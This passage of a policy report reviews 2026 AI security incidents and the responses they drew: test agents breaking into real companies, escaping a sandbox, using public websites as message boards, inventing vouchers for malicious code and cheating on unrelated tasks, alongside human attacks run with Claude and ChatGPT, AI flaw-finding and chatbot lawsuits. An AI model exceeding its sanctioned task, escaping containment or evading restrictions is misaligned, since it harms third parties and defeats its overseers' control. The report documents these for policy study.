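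Meta confirmed a similar break-in on 5 August. It, too, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

The same week, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed another incident. In 10 of 122 test runs in late July, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, much as the xz attacker had done. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic and shut everything down within about an hour. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything.

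Google was less forthcoming about its Gemini model, which had broken into three companies in May during tests run by Irregular. Google had known since July. *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's running list of such cases, records that Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said that disclosure had not been warranted because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google may well be right about the harm, but it made that judgment on its own, as ChoicePoint once did when deciding which victims to notify.

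### What outsiders found in the autumn

In September the news began to come from people outside the companies. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that agents had been using the wiki as a message board and that OpenAI had stayed quiet about it for weeks. Willison describes thousands of messages written by agents that were supposed to be doing web research. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported traces of agent activity on 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. Researchers then found that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of open-source packages, in May.

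OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had also used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It said the agents had read only public information and had not broken into anything. On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attack on a Department of Education website. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) adds that Transluce found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI.

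In October the Wikimedia Foundation reported that OpenAI's agents had made edits, launched failed attacks on a note-taking tool, and run hundreds of thousands of data queries. Separately, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

These episodes range from a real attack to little more than breaches of etiquette, so their number alone is not very informative. In each case, the agents left traces in public places where outsiders could find them. An agent that broke into a private company's network would leave no such traces, and the public would depend on the victim to notice the intrusion or the developer to admit it. OpenAI said in September that it was developing a framework for disclosing such behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

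### Misaligned models or a badly sealed test

People who agree on the facts of the intrusion disagree about its lesson. Some security specialists see familiar mistakes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the remedies as "older than the headline" and lists isolating anything that executes code and keeping credentials few and short-lived. In this view, only the attacker's speed and independence were new.

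The later incidents strongly support this view. Irregular's test environments were involved in cases at Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI, so one contractor's loose settings explain a good share of the incidents. The British institute had blocked its agents from its own systems but left them access to the internet. Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people intend. That description is fair, because the models had been wrongly told that nothing around them was real, though it is also convenient for the company that trained them.

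It fits the Hugging Face case less well. There OpenAI had built a barrier, and the agents got through it by finding unknown flaws. They also often understood that they were exceeding their task. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, drew attention to cheating on tasks unrelated to hacking, where agents lack the excuse of having been asked to hack. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), he compared the broader pattern to a pupil who cheats in every class, not just computer class. The German wiki case supports him, because the agents there were doing web research.

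OpenAI also found that some of its training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by unintended means, and that this behaviour became more common during training. Even in Anthropic's case, where the models' behaviour was easiest to excuse, Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising a real company.

Poor alignment probably explains the intrusion better than poor isolation does, but isolation is probably the quicker remedy. A properly sealed test would have protected Hugging Face regardless of the agents' goals. Engineers already know a good deal about how to build one, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stops at the right moment. OpenAI did find in preliminary experiments that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. But isolation will protect less as models get better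 at finding flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers doubted that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and it fits the usual definition because it did limited harm and revealed a larger danger. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

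### Subpoenas, bills and a lawsuit

State officials acted first. In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had also opened an inquiry that summer. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

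Members of Congress have introduced bills, but none has become law. Besides the proposals for a review board, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Banning a whole line of research would be a much larger step for Congress than creating a review board, which it has not yet done.

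On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI after the companies' leaders publicly supported slowing AI development. The subscribers allege that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

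Whatever its merits, the suit points to a real problem with pausing. A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in August, falls behind its rivals, but it may break the law if it agrees with them to pause together. The browser makers avoided this problem because each could refuse a certificate on its own.

### The White House accord

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. The White House set deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force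 sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

A company that misses a voluntary deadline breaks no law. The companies must also choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is an odd order. If they can choose anyone, they will have the same reason to look for a lenient auditor as the vendors Anderson described. Choosing a well-known firm would not guarantee a rigorous audit, since auditors from such firms passed DigiNotar.

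The best defence of the accord is its speed. It came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while Congress was still drafting legislation, and a company that already has a safety team and an auditor will find a later law easier to accept. The promises may also have more force than they seem to, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. A company that announced an audit and never held one would be taking a legal risk, provided the commission was willing to enforce a deal the White House made and the promise was specific enough for a breach to be clear.

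For now, the subpoenas are the main part of the response that the companies cannot refuse, and they can only compel the companies to hand over documents or testify. OpenAI's monitoring and its 30-minute rule are company policies, which its leaders can relax when they face a deadline. Microsoft's development rules also began as company policy and lasted, but Microsoft had customers who were tracking how much each worm cost them. In this attack, Hugging Face bore most of the damage even though it was not running the test.

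## AI systems that find software flaws: Mythos, PHP2Shell and the cryptography findings

The Hugging Face intrusion caused alarm because AI agents had broken into a real company. Three other episodes in 2026 caused alarm before any large-scale harm, because of what AI models had shown they could find. In April, Anthropic announced a model that had discovered serious flaws in every major operating system. In October, the team behind PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, rushed out patches for two flaws that researchers had found with AI. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption now in use. These episodes fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later. But people who had seen no harm had to decide how much to trust those describing the danger.

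### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

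Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, so other developers could expect to reach the same level as their own models improved. The company thought this would happen soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. Its Project Glasswing gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

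Anthropic said that over 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it could not describe most of them. For many, it published only a hash, a short string computed from the details, like those used in certificate logs. The hash reveals nothing useful to an attacker. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company already had them in April.

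Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to other security professionals, in three tiers of access.

### Whether the warning was marketing

Some people dismissed the warning as marketing hype, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* mentions. They had some reason to be suspicious, because calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is, and Anthropic planned to charge its partners once the free use ran out. Outsiders could also check very few of the flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies,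 which could mean either that the danger was real or that holding a model back was good publicity.

Outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic's claims. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the flaws Anthropic had reported. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, especially at multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security reported that the institute also found the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

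About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview overcame those limits and completed both of the institute's simulated networks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network in every completed run, though nobody was defending it and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. Anthropic's main claim held up, although the company had a motive to exaggerate.

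### A voluntary framework and an overnight recall

On 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Much of it concerned cyber defence. The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives for protecting civilian agencies and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools. It gave the Treasury the same deadline to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to patch first.

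Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, would also use a classified test to decide which models were capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had set 90 days, according to Politico reporting cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The order stated expressly that this part did not authorize compulsory licensing.

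Ten days later, on the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5, which was already on public release, or the related Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and the model found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

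Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. That argument is strong if the flaws were as minor as the company said. In April, however, Anthropic had emphasized how dangerous its best model was. The two positions are compatible, because a narrow jailbreak of a guarded model exposes much less than the unguarded model can do, but in both cases Anthropic was the main source for the size of the danger.

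The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic added safeguards before Fable 5 returned. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic said government researchers had tested both the new and earlier safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the earlier safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see what the recall achieved. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

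Visa and the browser makers could cut off a company for breaking their written rules. In this case, the government published no rule when it cut off a product that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people. Other developers learned that the government could cut off a product, but not what would cause it to. Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in law.

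### Why finding outran fixing

By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credited AI with most of the increase. It also found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent, which means the number of exploited flaws had about doubled too.

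Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the number to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft owns its code, pays its engineers and has released patches on a fixed schedule since 2003. Many of the maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports have none of these advantages. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers may have fixed some of the others without anyone updating the ledger, but probably not most of them.

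A developer can run many copies of a model, each searching a different piece of code. To repair a flaw, someone who knows the program must confirm that it is real, change the code without breaking anything, test the result and publish it. Suppose a project receives 50 sound reports a week and its maintainers can handle five. After ten weeks, 450 reports are waiting, which is 90 weeks of work. Doubling the number of maintainers from the start would still leave 400 waiting. Models can also draft patches, but someone still has to review them, and the xz attack showed the danger of accepting seemingly helpful code too readily.

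Without the backlog, AI could remove a disadvantage that Anderson thought defenders could hardly escape. On his assumptions, a defender with 10 million hours of testing had only a 1 percent chance of finding the attacker's bug. If AI made testing 1,000 times faster, the same effort would equal 10 billion hours and find more than 99.99 percent of the bugs. But if the defender fixed only 4 percent of those, the attacker's bug would have a 96 percent chance of staying open, and AI would speed up attackers' testing too.

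Publishing a fix also starts a race between attackers and the users who need to install it, as it did with Berkeley's patch in 1988. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes published flaws as in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones. A model that can read the patch and write the attack leaves users even less time to install the patch.

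The government's clearinghouse could help by removing duplicate reports and putting the worst flaws first. But the same executive order told the White House budget office to look for grant money for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. Money for maintainers would do more to help fix flaws, which takes longer than finding them.

### PHP2Shell and the early leak

The two PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. Security researchers reported them after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The PHP team scheduled the patches for 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but word spread before then.

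For a few hours, website owners knew of a serious flaw but had no patch for it. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) collected advice from that day. One programmer suggested blocking file uploads but warned that this was only a stopgap. Gina Peter Banyard, one of PHP's developers, had already said, in reply to a similar suggestion, that only an update would help, adding, "I sadly know too much." The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

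Decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attacks recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patch. The attacker may have learned of the flaws through the leak or found them independently. Independent discovery is more likely now that several companies' models can find such flaws.

Accounts of what followed seem to conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported "mass activity" soon after the release, while SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, suggests the opposite. Both may be right if attackers tried the flaws on many servers but seldom got in. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported successful attacks on a large scale.

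Fast patching may explain this, or the flaws may have been harder to use than people feared. Some servers also remained at risk. The team released fixes for four recent versions of PHP, but many servers run older ones, and according to unconfirmed reports the flaws went back as far as PHP 5, released in 2004. Owners of those servers are in much the same position as the home users who were still spreading Blaster two years after its patch.

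### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. They rely on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and extremely hard to solve. The two main methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one, but NIST has approved "post-quantum" standards based on different problems.

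On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account (Anthropic, 2026). Each had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had told the government. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, and the post-quantum standards did not share them. The companies did not disclose the affected algorithms, the methods used to find the weaknesses or the exact dates of discovery. Neither the companies nor the government would say whether the discoveries only weakened the algorithms or broke them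 completely (Johnson, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA wanted removed and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes his post. Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a very common curve of that size, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

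Cryptographers may call a curve broken even when the attack is far too slow to use. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. They would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, because that is 268 million times faster. But a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. The same machine would complete a 2⁷⁰-step attack in about 20 minutes. The official assurances suggest something closer to the 2¹⁰⁰ case, but the public cannot check.

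Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticised this secrecy. NIST owns the civilian standards, yet its only statement by then named no algorithms and seemed to address different research. Soghoian feared that people, left with rumours, would rush into costly changes that could take important systems down. The companies had a reasonable case for withholding their methods, since other laboratories are working on similar models, but a weaker one for withholding the names of the algorithms. If Valsorda is right, any expert could already work out where to look from the NSA's guidance, while ordinary administrators still did not know which of their systems were at risk.

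### Whether a ready replacement made quick action possible

A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method can't be patched, so every affected system has to switch to another method. Both ends of a connection must support the new one, just as chip cards needed chip terminals. NIST began looking for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. If the weaknesses had been found in 2015, officials could have issued a warning but would have had no approved replacement to recommend.

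Deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant encryption already existed too, so officials and companies only had to bring them forward. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, an executive order in June had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, Google was aiming for 2029, and new purchases for national security systems had to use the new algorithms from 1 January 2027. Eight large technology companies backed the faster switch on the day of the NSA's warning, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027.

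The replacement made the quick response possible, but it had already been available for two years, and most organisations still planned to take years more to adopt it. The discovery made the switch urgent, much as the Target breach sped up a move to chip cards that Visa had already scheduled. So far, it has changed organisations' plans more than their systems. The NSA can require the switch in the most sensitive government networks, and browser makers could eventually refuse the old methods, as they once refused certificates that used an outdated hash function. Most other organisations are still only advised to switch.

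The replacement is also less certain than it looked in the autumn. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had found no practical attack, and outside cryptographers saw no threat to systems in use, but the company was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Otto reports that the NSA therefore stressed being able to replace an algorithm as much as choosing a strong one. The agency's advice starts with an inventory of where an organisation uses public-key algorithms, the kind of list that nobody had for Log4j in 2021.

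## AI-assisted attacks that changed little and chatbot harms that brought laws

Officials moved deadlines in response to the encryption findings before anyone had reported a loss. Between September 2025 and July 2026, human attackers used AI models to spy on companies and governments, copy a large part of Mexico's public records and wreck a company's database. These attacks did real damage but changed very little. No law followed, and few people outside the security profession remember any of them. In roughly the same period, a handful of lawsuits about teenagers and chatbots led states to pass new laws and two leading companies to restrict what minors could do.

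### Three attacks and what officials did about them

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes it works for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports "a handful" of confirmed intrusions among roughly 30 targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

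Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the group's requests. In its two worked examples, operators spent minutes approving what had taken Claude hours, so their share of the time was closer to 5 percent. But they also chose the targets and decided when to break in and what to take, which were the most important decisions. They had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work.

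Anthropic spent ten days banning accounts and warning victims, and then improved its detection systems. The House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic, Google and a quantum-security company to testify. The hearing, on 17 December, also covered quantum computing, and LaCasse's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that nobody made a concrete legislative proposal. One chairman, Andy Ogles, suggested a bipartisan working group. Anthropic's witness asked for rapid government testing of new models and a channel for developers to share intelligence about attacks. The executive order of June 2026 provided for government testing, but it came after the Mythos announcement and allowed developers to decline to give early access. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* found that the campaign had prompted no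 emergency debate at the United Nations or NATO.

The second attack was much larger. From December 2025 to February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, with AI doing about three-quarters of the work, according to Digital Spirits' essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026). Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that uncovered the breach, said the thief took 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million taxpayer records (Claims Journal, 2026). Mexico has only about 130 million people, so those records must include companies, dead taxpayers or duplicates. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* also reports 15.5 million stolen vehicle records. Some of the stolen files concerned victims of domestic violence.

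The attacker also got into the water utility that serves Monterrey. The security firm Dragos found that Claude had identified the systems that control the physical equipment and planned a route to them, though the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them. The attempt to reach those systems failed.

At first, none of the institutions Gambit named confirmed a breach. According to Claims Journal, the electoral institute said it had found none, the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected, and the tax authority did not immediately comment. The anticorruption ministry opened investigations, partly to find out whether employees had misused their own passwords (Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*).

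Some caution about Gambit's figures is reasonable because Gambit published them on the day it announced $61 million in funding. However, Anthropic confirmed that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards, and both Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts involved. OpenAI said its models had refused to help, which is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account that ChatGPT advised the attacker on moving through the networks.

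The third attack was the smallest and the most automated. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 1 July 2026) describes what the security firm Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on one company's production server and deleted whole databases. Clark's best evidence of automation is that the agent took only 31 seconds to diagnose a failed login and correct the cause. The agent never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would have recovered nothing.

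Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to the operator behind the agent. Aaron Walton, an analyst quoted in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), complained that later reports applied the name to the AI and overlooked the person, who seemed to be an amateur. By 20 July, Clark (2026) was reporting in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the same operator had returned with purpose-built ransomware.

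ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, issued a notice titled *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026). On 7 July, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced plans for a "Cyber Shield" that would use AI agents for defence (Assured, 2026). Such a plan takes longer than six days to prepare, so JadePuffer is unlikely to have caused it.

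### Whether the storyteller matters more than the harm

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion three weeks after the first JadePuffer report, and officials reacted differently to it than to JadePuffer. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. Digital Spirits described people's surprise at the intrusion as unexpected, because earlier incidents had already shown that models could escape from tests, run attacks and cause large losses.

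The essay suggests that the difference lay mostly in presentation. An AI that escapes and hacks a company makes a good story, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which people regard as authorities, explained that it mattered. By contrast, a small security firm announced the Mexican breach, and JadePuffer got little coverage outside the specialist press. Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos Preview got out of its sandbox and posted on public web pages without being told to, but that report was deep in a 244-page document.

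GTG-1002 does not fit this explanation. The developer published a dedicated report with a clear story about Chinese spies and an AI hacker, and newspapers put it on their front pages, but the result was one hearing. Authority and a good story can explain why people hear of an incident, but evidently not why officials act on it.

Several rival explanations deserve a test against the same events.

| | GTG-1002 | Mexican breach | JadePuffer | Hugging Face |
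|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer published a full account | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A named victim confirmed the attack | No | No, two denied it | No | Yes |
| A human attacker to blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officials pressed the AI developer afterwards | One hearing | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes |

The absence of demands from victims explains why these attacks changed little better than the victims' location does. Anthropic did not name GTG-1002's victims, Clark did not name JadePuffer's, and Mexican agencies had every reason to deny a breach that would have embarrassed them, though Hugging Face did announce its own breach. Location may well be why Washington ignored the Mexican breach, but it cannot be why Mexico did so little.

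Differences in who was to blame explain the table equally well. At the December hearing, members of Congress talked mainly about foreign adversaries. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025) quotes one chairman calling China "our most significant cyber threat actor". When a foreign spy service is behind an attack, the developer looks like another victim. Nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI was the only party to question.

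Still, reform can follow even when there is an attacker to blame. Russian spies carried out the SolarWinds attack and hackers linked to China stole Microsoft's signing key, yet both incidents led officials to demand changes from the supplier. In those cases, a company within the government's reach had been careless, and the officials' own departments had been hit. Anthropic, however, had caught GTG-1002 itself, closed the accounts and disclosed the campaign publicly, so officials had little to demand of it.

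The lack of an obvious remedy is a weaker explanation of the difference, because Hugging Face had no ready legislative remedy either and Congress has passed nothing since. It does help explain why none of the four produced a law. JadePuffer, for example, got in through a flaw that CISA had listed as under attack since May 2025. Clark advised server owners to install the patch and stop using default keys, but they had been ignoring similar advice since Code Red.

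Four events cannot settle the matter, particularly when two of the explanations predict the same result in every column. I infer only that a developer's announcement helps, but officials seem to need a victim who speaks up and a company they can hold responsible, as they had in the chatbot cases.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her complaint alleged that the product was defective and had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship. Two Texas families sued in December. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more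 suits against OpenAI followed in November, some about adults.

The companies denied that they were legally responsible, and suicide rarely has a single cause. But in May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed. The judge treated Character.AI's app as a product for the purpose of her claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

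Both companies changed their products before any court ordered them to. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the Raines sued. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress. Character.AI went further and stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November, an expensive step because those conversations were its main product. Either measure works only if the company can tell who is a minor, and in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT.

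California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, was already before the legislature when the Raines sued. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A company must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish and follow a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images for these users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

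New York had acted first with a narrower law, enforced by its attorney general, that took effect in November 2025. The Washington and Oregon legislatures passed their own bills in March 2026. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January under existing consumer-protection law.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. His order exempted child-safety laws from that proposal.

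### Why a few families moved faster than 195 million records

SB 243 became law a year after Garcia sued, whereas Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 led to a hearing that produced no concrete proposals. Part of the reason is that the public knew who the chatbots had harmed. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and the families had the chat logs, so the public could read what the chatbots had written. By contrast, a Mexican taxpayer whose record leaked may never learn of it, and will struggle to trace any later misuse to the leak.

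The courts mattered because plaintiffs like Garcia could sue without first persuading legislators that chatbots were a priority. Once the judge let her case go ahead, Character.AI knew it might have to hand over internal documents and defend itself before a jury. GTG-1002's victims would have had a harder time. They had little chance of successfully suing Chinese intelligence, and to win against Anthropic they would have had to show that it was responsible for the actions of a customer who had deceived it.

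Legislators also knew what to ask for. Warnings, age limits and parental controls are familiar from films, alcohol and social media, and a reminder every three hours costs a software company almost nothing. The free credit freezes that followed the Equifax breach fit the same pattern. A costlier California proposal failed. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm and certain other harms. He said the bill might amount to a total ban.

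Children may be a special case. Legislators of both parties had spent years arguing about teenagers and social media, so they had draft bills, allies and grievances ready before the first chatbot lawsuit. If that is the main reason these laws passed quickly, their speed is weak evidence of how governments would respond to an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network, even one with named victims and a careless supplier.

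It is also not yet known whether the new rules protect anyone. A reminder every three hours may do little for a teenager in distress, and companies do not have to start sending California their yearly reports on crisis referrals until July 2027. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also meant that no jury in those cases would decide whether a chatbot's maker is liable for what the chatbot tells a child.

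## Why some responses lasted and others faded

California's chatbot law has been in force for eleven months, which is too short a time to show whether it will last. Most older responses began at least five years ago. Comparing them shows which features the lasting ones shared and whether the failed ones had those features too.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "who pays" means who bears the cost of the protection. The last column measures time from the crisis or, for the card rules, from their introduction.

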